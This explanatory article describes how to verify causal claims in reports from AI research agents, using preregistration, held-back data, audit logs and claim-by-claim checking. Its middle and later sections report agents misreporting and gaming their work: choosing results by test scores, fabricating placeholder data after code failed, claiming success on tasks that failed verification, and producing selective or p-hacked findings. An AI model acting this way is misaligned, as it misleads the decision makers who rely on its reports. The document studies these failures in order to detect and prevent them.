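# How to check causal explanations that AI research agents give to decision makers

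## What AI research agents produce and what a causal explanation asserts

An AI research agent is a language model (a program that writes text by predicting what is likely to come next) with tools that let it search, run analyses and write a report answering a person's question, all with little human help. By autumn 2026, such reports included full empirical studies, with data, statistical estimates and an explanation of the result. That explanation usually contains a causal claim, a statement that changing one thing would change another. A city official or a minister is likely to act on the causal claim, which is the hardest part to check by reading the report.

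### From question to report

Some agents work on documents and others work on data. "Deep research" agents work on documents. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes a minimal version with three tools, which search the web, fetch a page, and stop the run. A search returns titles, addresses and short snippets. The agent fetches the pages it wants and adds them to a pool of evidence. It can repeat these steps any number of times before writing a structured report from the pool. The benchmark grades the report on whether the pool supports it, whether it reconciles its sources, and whether it covers the task. An agent could do well on all three and still repeat a false causal claim if the studies it found share a flaw.

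Governments already use tools of this general kind. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) describes a tool from the British organisation Nesta that finds and synthesises policy evidence. Forty users at the Department of Health and Social Care had tried it in a pilot.

Data-analysing agents query a database or download a dataset and compute something new. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) presents an extreme case, in which the agent gets a structured database and generic tools but no question, and must decide for itself what is worth finding. According to *DataSTORM* (2026), most deep research systems synthesise web text very well but perform poorly on databases, where findings come from formal queries and statistical patterns. The paper's own agent beat OpenAI's Deep Research on a database of armed conflicts, in both automatic and expert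 evaluations.

A checker can read the studies that a synthesis cites for a causal claim. When an agent has analysed the data itself, there may be no earlier study, so the checker needs the agent's data and code.

The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE), run by the Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich, shows how many such analyses agents can produce. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that the project generated 1,000 empirical papers on policies around the world between January and April 2026. Researchers in J-PAL's worldwide network have conducted a little over 1,100 randomised policy trials in total, according to J-PAL's *Introduction to randomized evaluations*. The comparison overstates the agents' productivity, since a trial requires recruiting people and following them up, whereas APE's agents only download existing data.

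Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* describes how an AI system produces research papers. The system mainly uses Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, to propose ideas, write the statistical scripts, fetch real data from public sources, run the analysis, and draft and revise the paper. Eleven other models from seven providers rank the ideas, audit the code and review the drafts, so that no model evaluates its own work. If the data for a question are unavailable, the agent moves to another question. This is much better than inventing data, but it means the question in a finished paper may have been chosen because data were available for it.

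Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite then judges each paper in a tournament against other papers, including human-written ones from leading economics journals, which are a demanding comparison. Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, analysed the standings of 981 AI-generated and 41 human papers. The human papers averaged 1743 on the Elo scale used in chess, and the AI papers 1263. Under the usual chess formula, the higher-rated side wins about 94% of the time with a gap that large. Zampa also found that AI papers scored higher on topics with a dense existing literature, with no such pattern among the human papers. Agents may therefore do their best work when they can follow a familiar template, though Zampa treats this reading as suggestive because there were so few human papers.

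A high rank in the tournament doesn't make a paper correct. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott say they did not know the quality of their 1,000 papers, because paying skilled people to review them all would have cost too much.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, has run a smaller experiment with Paperwright, a system he built in August 2026 and describes in *AI-Generated Economics Papers*. Someone types a topic, and Anthropic's model Claude picks a question, reads the literature, gathers data, writes and time-stamps an analysis plan, runs the analysis, writes the paper, puts it before simulated referees, and checks every number, quotation and citation against its source. Furman (2026) says in *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman* that he gave the system one sentence about the UK's minimum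 wage, taught a class, had lunch, and had 90 pages three hours after the request.

The request isn't always so short. For a paper on whether data centres raise local electricity prices, the prompt that Furman reproduces is a long paragraph that names the data files, the estimators and the kind of theoretical model to build. Much of that study's design therefore came from a person, and a reader who wants to know where a design came from should ask to see the prompt. The paper covers 182 US counties and follows household electricity prices for six years from the opening of each county's first data centre. It detects no effect, with an estimated fall in prices of about 0.4% and a standard error of 0.7. Furman warns that nobody has verified or edited any of these papers.

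He is much more confident about facts. *AI economic research is getting really good* (Irwin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the output of a system with fact-checking agents is "completely reliable". This may be close to right for facts, since a second agent can trace each figure back to a table. Causal claims can't be checked this way. An agent can look up whether employment stood at 52%, but no dataset records what employment would have been under a different policy.

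Furman also told Irwin that if he were running the Council today he would, with regret, choose current AI systems over 20 staff economists. Several of his peers objected. In the replies collected in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026), they discussed the human skill of reading a room, the training of future senior economists, and whether faster tools create more demand for economists, but not whether the AI systems' causal claims would be true. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) has since gone further, arguing that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the Council's staff of 35 did. If he is even partly right, fewer economists will handle analyses like these before they reach decision makers.

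### The parts of a causal explanation

In an invented example, a city halves its bus fares. An AI research agent later reports that the cut raised employment among low-income residents from 50% to 52% within a year, after a three-month lag, because cheaper travel let people look for work across a wider area.

The agent's sentence contains several claims, and some could be true while others are false. The *effect* is the difference that the cause makes to the outcome, here 2 percentage points. The *lag* is the time between the cause and its effect, here three months. The *mechanism* is the chain of steps through which the cause is said to produce the effect: fares fall, travel gets cheaper, people look for work further from home, and more of them find it. A *mediator* is a variable on that chain that the cause changes and that in turn changes the outcome. The most important mediator here is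 the size of the area in which people look for work.

A causal diagram puts all of this on paper. Each variable gets a name, and an arrow runs from each cause to whatever it directly affects. The agent's explanation comes out as a single line:

fare cut → cheaper travel → wider job search → employment

Now suppose that the local economy was growing. Growth raises the city's revenue, which makes a fare cut affordable, and it also leads employers to hire. In the diagram, growth would have one arrow to the fare cut and another to employment. It would be a *confounder*, which is something that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so can make them move together even if neither affects the other. Leaving a variable out of the diagram is also a claim, so anyone who accepts the single line as complete accepts that there was no confounder.

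A checker has to know what the 2 points measure before asking whether the figure is right. The *estimand* is the exact quantity that an analysis should measure, including which effect, on whom, and over what period. In the example, it might be the average effect of the halved fares, twelve months after the cut, on the employment rate of residents whose income was below a stated line before the cut. The group is defined by income before the cut because people who found work could otherwise stop counting as low-income and drop out of the figures. A policy that worked could then look like one that failed.

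*Identification* is the set of assumptions and the research design that let data reveal a causal effect and not only an association. The rise from 50% to 52% is a comparison of before with after, and it equals the effect of the fare cut only if employment would otherwise have stayed at 50%. A common way to deal with this is *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. Suppose the invented agent used a similar city that left its fares alone:

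| Employment among low-income residents (invented) | Before the fare cut | One year after |
|---|---|---|
| City that halved fares | 50% | 52% |
| Comparison city | 48% | 48% |

The estimate is (52 − 50) − (48 − 48) = 2 percentage points. The design requires that, without the fare cut, employment in the first city would have changed by as much as it did in the second, an assumption economists call parallel trends. The two cities need not start from the same level, because the subtraction removes any fixed gap between them. Nobody can observe directly whether the assumption holds, because the first city did cut its fares. The estimate also depends heavily on the comparison city's figures. If employment there had risen from 48% to 50%, the estimate would be zero, even with the same figures for the city that cut its fares.

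### Three kinds of question

Readers often slide between questions that need different evidence. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts them into association, intervention and counterfactual.

An association question is about whether two things tend to occur together, such as whether low-income people work more in cities with cheap buses than in cities with expensive ones. Data on fares and employment can answer this without any causal assumptions. The answer is useful for prediction, but it doesn't show what would happen if a city changed its fares.

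"What will happen to employment if a city halves its fares?" is an intervention question. Somebody decides to change the fare, so the factors that used to determine it, such as the health of the city's budget, no longer do. A randomised trial answers the question by assigning the change at random. A study of past data has to rely on assumptions such as parallel trends.

A counterfactual question is about how a past event would have turned out under different conditions, such as whether the residents who found work that year would have stayed out of work under the old fares. The agent's word "raised" is a counterfactual claim about one city in one year. Difference-in-differences can estimate the average effect, but it can't identify which people got jobs because of the fare cut. A net gain of 2 points could mean that 2 residents in every 100 gained work and nobody lost it, or that 5 gained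 work and 3 lost it, perhaps because commuters from further out took jobs near where those 3 lived. The difference would matter to a council deciding whether to compensate anyone.

A decision maker in another city wants to know what an intervention would do there, but the agent's report is about a counterfactual, what would have happened in the first city had something been different. To use the report, the decision maker needs a reason to think its answer also applies to their city.

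### What the mechanism adds

An effect size describes what happened in one place, while the mechanism gives a reason to expect the same or a different result elsewhere. If lower fares raised employment by letting people look for work over a wider area, the policy should work again where there are vacancies farther away than people can currently afford to travel and buses run to them at the right hours. It should do little in a compact town where most jobs are within walking distance. The mechanism also implies that cutting evening services to pay for the lower fares would undermine the policy, because people would have no bus to or from jobs with evening hours.

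Other mechanisms fit the same 2 points and lead to different advice. Perhaps passengers used the money they saved on fares to pay for childcare, in which case a cash grant might do as well and would also reach people who never take the bus. Or perhaps the bus company ran more buses to carry the extra passengers and hired local drivers. Then the gain would stop once the company had filled its vacancies, and a city with spare seats on its buses should expect no gain.

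Furman's data-centre paper gives an explanation that a decision maker could use. Its model treats a new data centre as a large customer that helps to pay the grid's fixed costs, so household prices should rise only if the utility recovers too little from the data centre or if the utility's own costs grow. If the model is right, a regulator elsewhere knows which contract terms to look at, and shouldn't rely on the null result where the data centre has negotiated a very low rate. But showing that a model accounts for a result does not by itself test the mechanism, and the public records that the agent used do not show how much electricity each facility draws.

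### Why a fluent explanation costs so little

The finance researchers Novy-Marx and Velikov have shown how quickly a language model can write different explanations for the same result, in an experiment described in Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*. They searched company accounts for signals that might predict which shares would do well, began with more than 30,000 candidates, and kept 95 that passed their tests and were new. For each of the 95, they had Claude write four complete papers, each with a different hypothesis and theoretical justification for the same result. The 380 papers took roughly 12 hours. Novy-Marx and Velikov note that in an earlier round, some of the literature cited in support did not exist.

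The statistical patterns had been tested, but the explanations were post hoc, written after the result was known and not tested on anything else. Passing off such explanations as predictions is called HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known), and people did it long before language models. The experiment shows that a well-written justification with citations can accompany almost any result. It doesn't show that an agent told to find the true explanation would do as badly, because the researchers asked for four different stories.

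A little probability shows what follows for a reader. Let E be the event that the agent produces a convincing paragraph about wider job search. Then

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(E if the mechanism is real) / P(E if it is not).

Someone who gave the mechanism a 1 in 4 chance starts at odds of 1 to 3. If the agent would have written an equally convincing paragraph whether or not the mechanism was real, the fraction equals 1, and even a very good paragraph leaves the odds at 1 to 3. To change the odds, the agent has to do something that would probably have turned out differently if the mechanism were false, such as running a test that could fail and reporting any failure. Agents can do this. In another Paperwright paper, on US government debt, the planned test didn't work because the Treasury's advance guidance had left no surprises to measure, and by Furman's account the paper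 reports the failure in full.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that a language model asked for an explanation returns text that is probable given its training data, without access to the mechanism it describes. The paper compares this to confabulation, in which patients with certain brain injuries sincerely give false reasons for what they do. It also cites psychological experiments from 1977 in which healthy subjects made up reasons for their own choices. The argument is slightly too strong for an agent with data tools, because its estimates do come from real data, but its causal explanation of those estimates may still come only from its training data. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) examined the reasons that models gave for their own answers about affordable housing and concludes that such explanations need validation and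 are not evidence in themselves. The same rule seems right for explanations of broader subjects, such as a city's job market.

Readers are also a source of error. *A Model of Competing Narratives* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2020) treats the stories in political debate as simplified causal diagrams that people use to interpret correlations. *Narratives in economics* (2021) gives a typical example: trade policy → imports from China → employment. Rival politicians put different variables in the middle or arrange the variables differently. *Identifying economic narratives in large text corpora* (Schmidt, Lange and colleagues, 2025) summarises the theory as saying that such stories mislead by leaving out variables that matter or by reversing cause and effect.

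The bus-fare story could go wrong in the second way. Suppose cheap fares lead people to travel further, and people with jobs travel further to get to work. The true diagram is then fare cut → distance travelled ← employment, with the second arrow reversed. Distance is correlated with both fares and employment, and an agent that found both correlations could present them as two confirmed links in its chain. But in this diagram fares don't affect employment, so the 2 points must have come from something else.

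In Eliaz and Spiegler's model, people are drawn to the story and policy that together promise the most hopeful outcome. This should concern a mayor who has already announced a fare cut. The survey *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) notes a dispute over how well the model describes real people. Even with that dispute unsettled, it makes sense for a commissioner to decide what would count against a story before hearing it.

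The checks therefore begin before the agent runs, when the commissioner can still fix the question, the analysis and the rule for reaching a verdict without knowing which answer those choices will favour. When the report arrives, the checker splits it into separate claims and compares each with its evidence. The checker then looks for confounders before examining the lag and the mechanism, because if growth explains the 2 points, there is no effect left to time or explain. After that, the checker tests how far the answer depends on analytic choices, reruns the work with a different request, and has critics and automated verifiers challenge it. The decision maker receives the claims that survive, with a statement of how far to rely on them.

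## Before the agent runs: fixing the question, the analysis and the verdict rule

Preregistration means fixing and time-stamping a study's question, analysis and decision rule before anyone sees the results. Human researchers adopted it because every analysis involves many reasonable choices, and someone who tries enough of them will eventually find an impressive result in noise. Researchers usually test a result by its p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme if there were no effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 is "significant", and trying different analyses until one gives a p-value that low is *p-hacking*.

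*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) gives the example of Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell, which reported that bigger plates make people overeat and that cartoon stickers get children to eat more apples. Investigators found that the laboratory had often reanalysed its data until significant effects appeared. Journals retracted eighteen of its papers, and Wansink resigned.

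### How well preregistration works for people

Medicine adopted preregistration early. The American register ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now has more than half a million entries. Psychology and economics followed after large projects failed to reproduce many published results. In a 2015 psychology project, 97% of the original studies had significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did (Vaccaro, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, 2026).

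Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies, and Vaccaro takes this as early evidence that preregistration works. We would expect this pattern if preregistration curbs p-hacking, but it is only an association. Researchers who choose to preregister may also be more careful or test riskier ideas.

Researchers also depart from their plans, sometimes for good reasons, such as a survey that fails or a flaw they notice late. Vaccaro accepts departures that the researchers disclose and justify. A registry doesn't compare the finished paper with the plan, so somebody else has to. Registered reports are a stricter form of preregistration, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before there are any results. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) argue in *Preregistering NLP research* for using them in language technology research.

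### A plan for the bus-fare study

An agent can draft the plan, but a person should approve it, because it settles what the study is about. Wallsten (2026), in *What I Learned Running a Hundred-Page Empirical Study With AI*, describes a similar division of labour in a study of broadband subsidies. He specified the questions, designs and comparison groups, while Claude assembled the data and ran the regressions. He also reviewed the results and design choices at each step. Such review is a good way to catch mistakes, but it lets later choices respond to earlier results, and a reader needs a dated plan to see which choices did.

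For the invented bus-fare study, the plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Average effect of the halved fares, twelve months after the cut, on the employment rate of residents whose income was below a stated line before the cut |
| Sample | Everyone aged 18 to 64 who met the income test in the year before the cut, in this city and one named comparison city, including people who later move or earn more |
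| Main specification | Difference-in-differences between the month before the cut and the twelfth month after it |
| Controls | Age, education and last occupation, all measured before the cut |
| Expected lag window | Employment begins to rise two to six months after the cut |
| Mechanism, and what would refute it | Cheaper travel widens job search. Refuted if the average distance to the jobs people apply for does not grow relative to the comparison city, or grows only after employment has risen |
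| Verdict rule | "Supported" if the estimate is at least 1 percentage point and its 95% confidence interval excludes zero; otherwise "not supported" |
| Stopping rule | Run the main specification and five listed variations, then stop. Rerun only to fix a coding error, and log the error. If data are missing, report that and stop |

The controls leave out how far people travel to look for work. That distance is the mediator, so controlling for it would remove the part of the effect that the study is meant to find.

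The lag window matters because almost any delay sounds reasonable afterwards. A rise in the first month would count against the explanation because people need time to search, apply and start a job. A rise that began as late as month nine would also count against it. Without a window, an agent could describe either as the expected lag.

The 2-point estimate is large enough under the verdict rule, so the verdict depends on its precision. With a standard error of 0.8 points, the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 3.6, and the verdict is "supported". With a standard error of 1.2, it runs from about −0.4 to 4.4, and the verdict is "not supported". The data would still be compatible with a large gain, so a council shouldn't read that second verdict as proof that cheap fares do nothing. The lag and the mechanism need separate verdicts, since the effect could be real even if the explanation is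 wrong.

The commissioner needs to fix the verdict rule as well as the analysis, because an agent's verdicts can shift more than its estimates. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), two agents were told to favour a hypothesis, and this happened with one of them. The instruction to stop if data are missing is meant to keep the agent from making data up. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) cites logs in which agents made up placeholder data after their code failed, then reported results as if the analysis had worked.

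The commissioner should file the exact prompt, the model version and its settings with the plan, along with the number of trial runs. These items come from Vaccaro's template for experiments in which AI models are the subjects, but they also suit studies in which a model is the researcher. The template allows decisions that depend on the data if the rule for making them is set in advance. The bus-fare plan could name a second comparison city and require the agent to switch to it if, before the cut, employment growth in the first differed from growth in the city that cut fares by more than a specified amount.

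### Why a time stamp proves little

Ordinary preregistration protects best when the data don't exist yet, because nobody can try out analyses on them before registering a plan. In the bus-fare study, the employment figures already exist when the agent starts, and analyzing them costs almost nothing. According to *The 100x Research Institution*, Claude replicated and extended a study of voting by mail in under an hour for about ten dollars, when the original had taken months. An agent, or the person running it, could try fifty analyses in a morning and then register the one with the most attractive result. Furman's Paperwright system time-stamps its plans after gathering the data. There is no sign that it looks at the results before registering a plan, but the time stamp alone can't rule that out.

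Vaccaro quotes an argument that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment takes "$1 and 30 seconds", and replies that quick, cheap experiments make commitment more necessary. She is right, but they also make the commitment easier to fake, because people can run an experiment first and preregister it afterwards. Her template asks them to attest that data collection has not begun, which works only if they tell the truth.

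The answer may also have been in the model's training data. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, show that a test of a model's predictions is valid only if there is "no training leakage". The simplest way to meet this condition is to use test data that doesn't overlap with the model's training data. They gave GPT-4o the first half of each description for 10,000 bills from the US Congress and asked it to complete them. It completed 344 descriptions word for word. When they told it to ignore any information from after the bill was introduced, it still completed 330 word for word, so such an instruction is a poor safeguard.

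They also report that GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a bill passed the House 91.2% of the time. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 7.4% of the bills passed, so a model that always answered "no" would have been right 92.6% of the time. The exact completions are more convincing, but they probably understate the problem, since a model can learn how something turned out without memorising the text.

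Suppose a published study had already found that cheaper fares raised employment after three months. An agent that had read it could write a plan predicting a three-month lag, and then find that lag in the same city's data. The plan's time stamp would be accurate, but the prediction would add no evidence beyond the study it came from.

### Do AI systems select their results?

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. Machine-learning researchers build and choose a model using training and validation data, then measure its performance on test data kept separate. Choosing between models by their test scores is a form of p-hacking.

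For each system, Luo and colleagues took 20 research projects with five candidate results each, ranked in the same order on every kind of data. Then they reversed the test scores and left everything else unchanged, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same candidate.

| Share of 200 trials in which the system chose the candidate | Original scores | Test scores reversed |
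|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst in training and validation | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2: best in training and validation | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2: worst in training and validation | 0% | 49% |

In both systems, the bias came from the step that scores candidates, which had access to test results. Neither system trained its models on the test data. Both systems also sometimes used only part of the data, or made up a new dataset, without mentioning it in the paper.

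These systems ran on models that are now old, and later findings are mixed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reviewed every model call and all the code behind two agent-written papers, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. Seven of 11 respondents had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking, but the agents dropped their initial marketable claims in favour of negative results. In *FARS* (2026), reviewers checked AI-written papers against code and logs; 21 reviews (7.4%) mentioned fabricated results, and 37 mentioned numbers that contradicted each other. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites two more case studies from 2026 in which agents reported their results selectively.

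In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. Depending on the agent, between 54% and 98% of the reports contained a significant result. A single analysis fixed in advance would have produced one about 5% of the time. The request encouraged the agents to search for a significant result, so these rates don't apply to every commission. But a request to find out whether a fare cut worked may encourage a similar search if it comes from the mayor who cut the fares.

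### Making the plan harder to evade

The simplest remedy is a complete log of every prompt, script and result, starting before the agent drafts the plan. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for four kinds of flaw in AI-written research, some of which they had planted. The model was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code, though it also raised false alarms on 30% of the sound projects. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) likewise used auditing agents with full records to prevent leakage of test data and to detect forbidden downloads. But a log covers only the system that keeps it, so it misses trial runs done on another account. It also helps only if someone reads it.

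Holding back data is a stronger safeguard, because the agent can't choose its analysis based on results it hasn't seen. The city could hand over employment records from before the fare cut, let the agent choose its comparison city and controls by how well they track employment in that period, and release the later records only once the plan is on file. This works well for unpublished records. If the figures are public, the city must also cut off the agent's internet access, and the model may still have learned them in training.

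Holding back data protects against chance findings but not against confounding. If a growing economy both funded the fare cut and created the jobs, the held-back later records will show those jobs too, and the agent will make a false causal claim even if it planned the analysis honestly.

A commissioner can also limit what the agent may change. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, does this with four files. A contract states the task and its limits in plain language. An evaluation script, which the agent may not edit, runs each attempt on fixed data and returns a score. The agent edits a single analysis script, keeping a change if the score improves and undoing it otherwise. A log records every attempt, including crashes and changes the agent undid. After the search ends, the researcher scores the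 winning script once on data that were never in the agent's workspace.

Shin tried this on the problem of combining 23 forecasts of euro-area economic growth into one. Three independent searches made 661 attempts in total. The table shows the typical size of the errors relative to those of a simple average of the forecasts, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

| | Data used in the search (to 2016) | Held-back data (2017–2025) |
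|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| Run 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| Run 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

All three searches seemed to have found something, but Run 3 was worse than the simple average. The improvements in the other two runs are uncertain. With only 36 quarters of held-back data, neither is statistically significant, and Shin notes that the model might remember events from those years. The locked script also didn't make the agent obey the contract, which told it not to combine the given method with others. Run 2 drifted into a different kind of method, and Shin could see this only because of the log. Requirements should, where possible, be written as checks that block the next step. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had passed verification. Its claims matched the verification results only after its developers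 built such checks into the system.

Forecasting suits this design because a forecast has a score that everyone wants to improve, while a causal effect has no such score. If the evaluation script rewarded a large or significant effect of the fare cut, the loop would automate p-hacking. A better score for the bus-fare study would be how closely the comparison city's employment tracked the treated city's in the months before the cut. The effect itself would be calculated only once, at the end.

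The commissioner can guard against leakage from training by using data newer than the model. Ludwig and colleagues recommend using models with fixed, published weights and testing them on documents that appeared after the weights did, because developers may keep updating closed models. Confidential records that were never public also work. With either precaution, an agent with a search tool can still find the result if someone has already published it, so the commissioner also has to restrict the agent's searches. New data can't remove what the model has read about other cities. That knowledge is useful for writing a plan, as long as nobody counts it as independent confirmation.

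### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Agents often use a language model to produce the data as well as analyse them. In the bus-fare study, a model might read thousands of job applications and mark which ones show a wider search. Rewording the model's instructions could change the share it marks, and an agent could try different wordings until the labels supported the mechanism.

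Thomas and colleagues propose a way to stop this. The researcher finalizes the procedure using current models, then preregisters it with a rule for which future models are eligible. The confirmatory analysis runs on the first eligible model released afterwards, so nobody can have tuned the prompt against it beforehand.

The researchers tested the idea on two tasks in which the claimed effect was false by construction. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, when presumably none were. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in each of 100 food diaries had fewer calories, and should have chosen the later day about half the time. The researchers ran 20 models with 11 configurations of prompts and settings. They counted a result as a "hack" when a model judged at least 3% of the reviews to be AI-generated or chose the later day at least 53%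 of the time. They then checked whether the same configuration also produced a hack on the next model released.

It failed to do so in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own study in March 2026 and waited for the next model, Grok 4.20. Six of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model failed on it. When they simulated a researcher who deliberately chose the most promising configuration, the protocol still stopped at least 60% of hacks.

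Many of the hacks in the diary test may have been luck, because with 100 diaries and no real effect, chance alone would give a score of 53 or more about 31% of the time. By a count of the paper's published results, 44 of 184 usable combinations of model and configuration crossed the threshold, so a combination picked at random would have stayed below it 76% of the time, close to the protocol's success rate of 73%. A hack on one model therefore gave the researcher almost no information about the next. The protocol relies on this, but the test provides less evidence about deliberate manipulation strong enough to work on many models.

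Someone could also register many plans in secret and publish the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues reply that some registries block near-duplicates or eventually make every plan public. Waiting for a better model does not replace committing in advance, since four of the six models released after their preregistration still had at least one configuration that produced a hack. The median wait is about ten days.

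For the bus-fare study, this mainly protects the marking of job applications. A new model that runs the same code on the same employment records will get the same 2-point result, regardless of any problems with the comparison city. A newer model may also have been trained on more of the published results, so using one can worsen training leakage even though it makes prompt tuning harder.

### Leaving room for discovery

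One objection is that fixed plans suppress discovery. Shin's experiment gives this some support, since the most successful search departed from its instructions. Gunsilius and colleagues accept that a fully specified analysis would prevent selection, but say it would remove much of the flexibility that makes agents useful.

They offer a correction for an agent that has chosen its own analysis. Someone reruns the agent on random subsamples of the data, and compares how often it makes the same choice when the chosen analysis looks favourable and when it doesn't. If those shares are *a* and *b*, and the reported p-value is *p*, then

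corrected p-value = *p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*).

In a made-up example, the agent reports *p* = 0.03 and chooses the same analysis on 80% of the favourable subsamples but only 40% of the others. The corrected p-value is about 0.058, which is no longer significant. If the agent chose that analysis equally often in both groups, the p-value would stay at 0.03. The method takes many runs and works poorly for vague requests, because an agent told to "find me something interesting" may rarely choose the same analysis twice.

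Vaccaro's simpler reply to the objection is that preregistration doesn't forbid exploration, and researchers can report anything they find as long as they label it exploratory. The finding becomes much more credible if a new preregistered study then confirms it. Suppose the bus-fare agent finishes its planned analysis and notices that nearly all of the gain went to parents of young children. That could be the most useful finding in the report, or a chance result from checking thirty subgroups. The agent should put it in a separate section, with the number of subgroups it checked. The commissioner can then write a new plan with parents as the sample and carry it out in the next city that cuts its fares, since testing the same residents again would only find the same pattern.

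## Splitting the report into claims and comparing each with its evidence

The checker first finds the report's main conclusions. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, have a language model do this and tell it to expect roughly four to eight per report. The model must copy each conclusion in full, including any hedge, condition or exception in the neighbouring sentences. They tell it that the worst possible error is to keep only the confident half of a hedged statement. A human checker can easily make the same error.

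The checker then splits each conclusion into the effect, its size, the lag, the mechanism, the scope, and any confounders the agent claims to have excluded. For each part, the checker writes down the claim as worded and the evidence the report gives for it. Suppose the invented bus-fare report concludes: "Halving bus fares raised employment among low-income residents by 2 percentage points within a year, after a three-month lag, because cheaper travel widened the area in which people looked for work. Local economic growth does not explain the result."

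| Part | What the wording claims | Evidence in the report (invented) | Wording the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Without the fare cut, fewer residents would have had jobs | A comparison with one other city | "Employment rose more than in the comparison city" |
| Size | Exactly 2 points | An estimate of 2, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.6 | "By about 2 points (95% interval 0.4 to 3.6)" |
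| Lag | The effect takes three months to begin | A monthly chart in which the two cities diverge in month three | "The gap first appeared in month three" |
| Mechanism | Cheaper travel widened the job search, and the wider search got people jobs | Longer average bus journeys, and a study of job search in another city | "A wider job search is one possible reason" |
| Scope | Low-income residents, with no place or date | Residents below one income line in one city over one year | "Among low-income residents of this city that year" |
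| Confounders excluded | Local growth played no part | Flat employment in the comparison city | "The comparison city had no similar rise. We did not check for growth in this city alone" |

The claim about the mechanism goes furthest beyond its evidence. Passengers might make longer journeys to shop or see family, and a study of another city can't show what happened in this one. The word "raised" is harder to judge because it depends on the parallel trends assumption. At this stage the checker only needs to record that the claim relies on this assumption.

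Splitting a report into claims carries a risk, because claims that are each true can be combined into a false conclusion. Singha Roy and colleagues call this "unsupported composition". One study might show that cheap fares make people travel more, and another that people who look for jobs over a wider area find work sooner. An agent could cite both correctly and conclude that cheap fares raise employment, which neither study tested. After checking the individual claims, the checker has to go back to the words that join them, such as "because" and "therefore".

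### How the verb changes the claim

"Are linked to" means only that there is an association. "Raised" means that one particular change had an effect. "Drives" is a stronger claim, since the present tense suggests a general rule and the word suggests a main cause. "Contributed to" is still causal but leaves room for other causes. "Explains" is the easiest to misread, because a statistician who writes that fares explain a tenth of the variation in employment is describing an association, while a councillor will probably read it as a reason. Articles matter too, since "the reason" rules out other reasons that "a reason" would allow.

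In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of mismatch in 50 papers on interpretability, the study of how language models work internally. For each of 186 claims, they recorded which of Pearl's three levels (association, intervention or counterfactual) the method could establish and which the wording implied. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main annotation, with some human checking.

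Of the 185 scorable claims, 53.5% were worded more strongly than their method justified. In a typical case, researchers altered one component of a model and the model's behaviour changed, which is evidence about an intervention. They then called the component "the circuit" for that behaviour, which implies that no other component could produce it. The rate was about 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere in the papers, so a lack of space doesn't explain it. Human researchers presumably wrote most of these papers, so AI agents may have learned the habit from people.

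The exact figure depends on debatable choices. The annotators treated "may encode" as "encodes" because a hurried reader might, and the share falls to 47% if 12 conventional phrases count as harmless. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how readers could take the wording, not whether the findings were wrong. Their annotation guide puts "encodes" at the highest level, but their checklist for authors uses it as an example of association, so a fixed list of verbs is a poor test. Replacing a doubtful verb with a description of what the agent measured is safer.

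Most of the checklist is also useful for policy reports. It requires the author to state the estimand, the level of the method and the level of the claim. If the claim's level is higher than the method's, the author must either get stronger evidence or weaken the wording. The author must also state which alternatives remain and where the result stops applying.

### How often agents overclaim

Singha Roy and colleagues published a measure of overclaiming, SmoothScore, in October 2026. They say an agent "smooths" when it turns mixed or limited evidence into a conclusion that is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. A model first extracts the agent's conclusions. A *support agent* then searches the full text of every cited document for evidence supporting each one, and a *skeptic agent* searches the same documents for anything that contradicts or limits it. Another model groups the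 evidence from both agents by topic.

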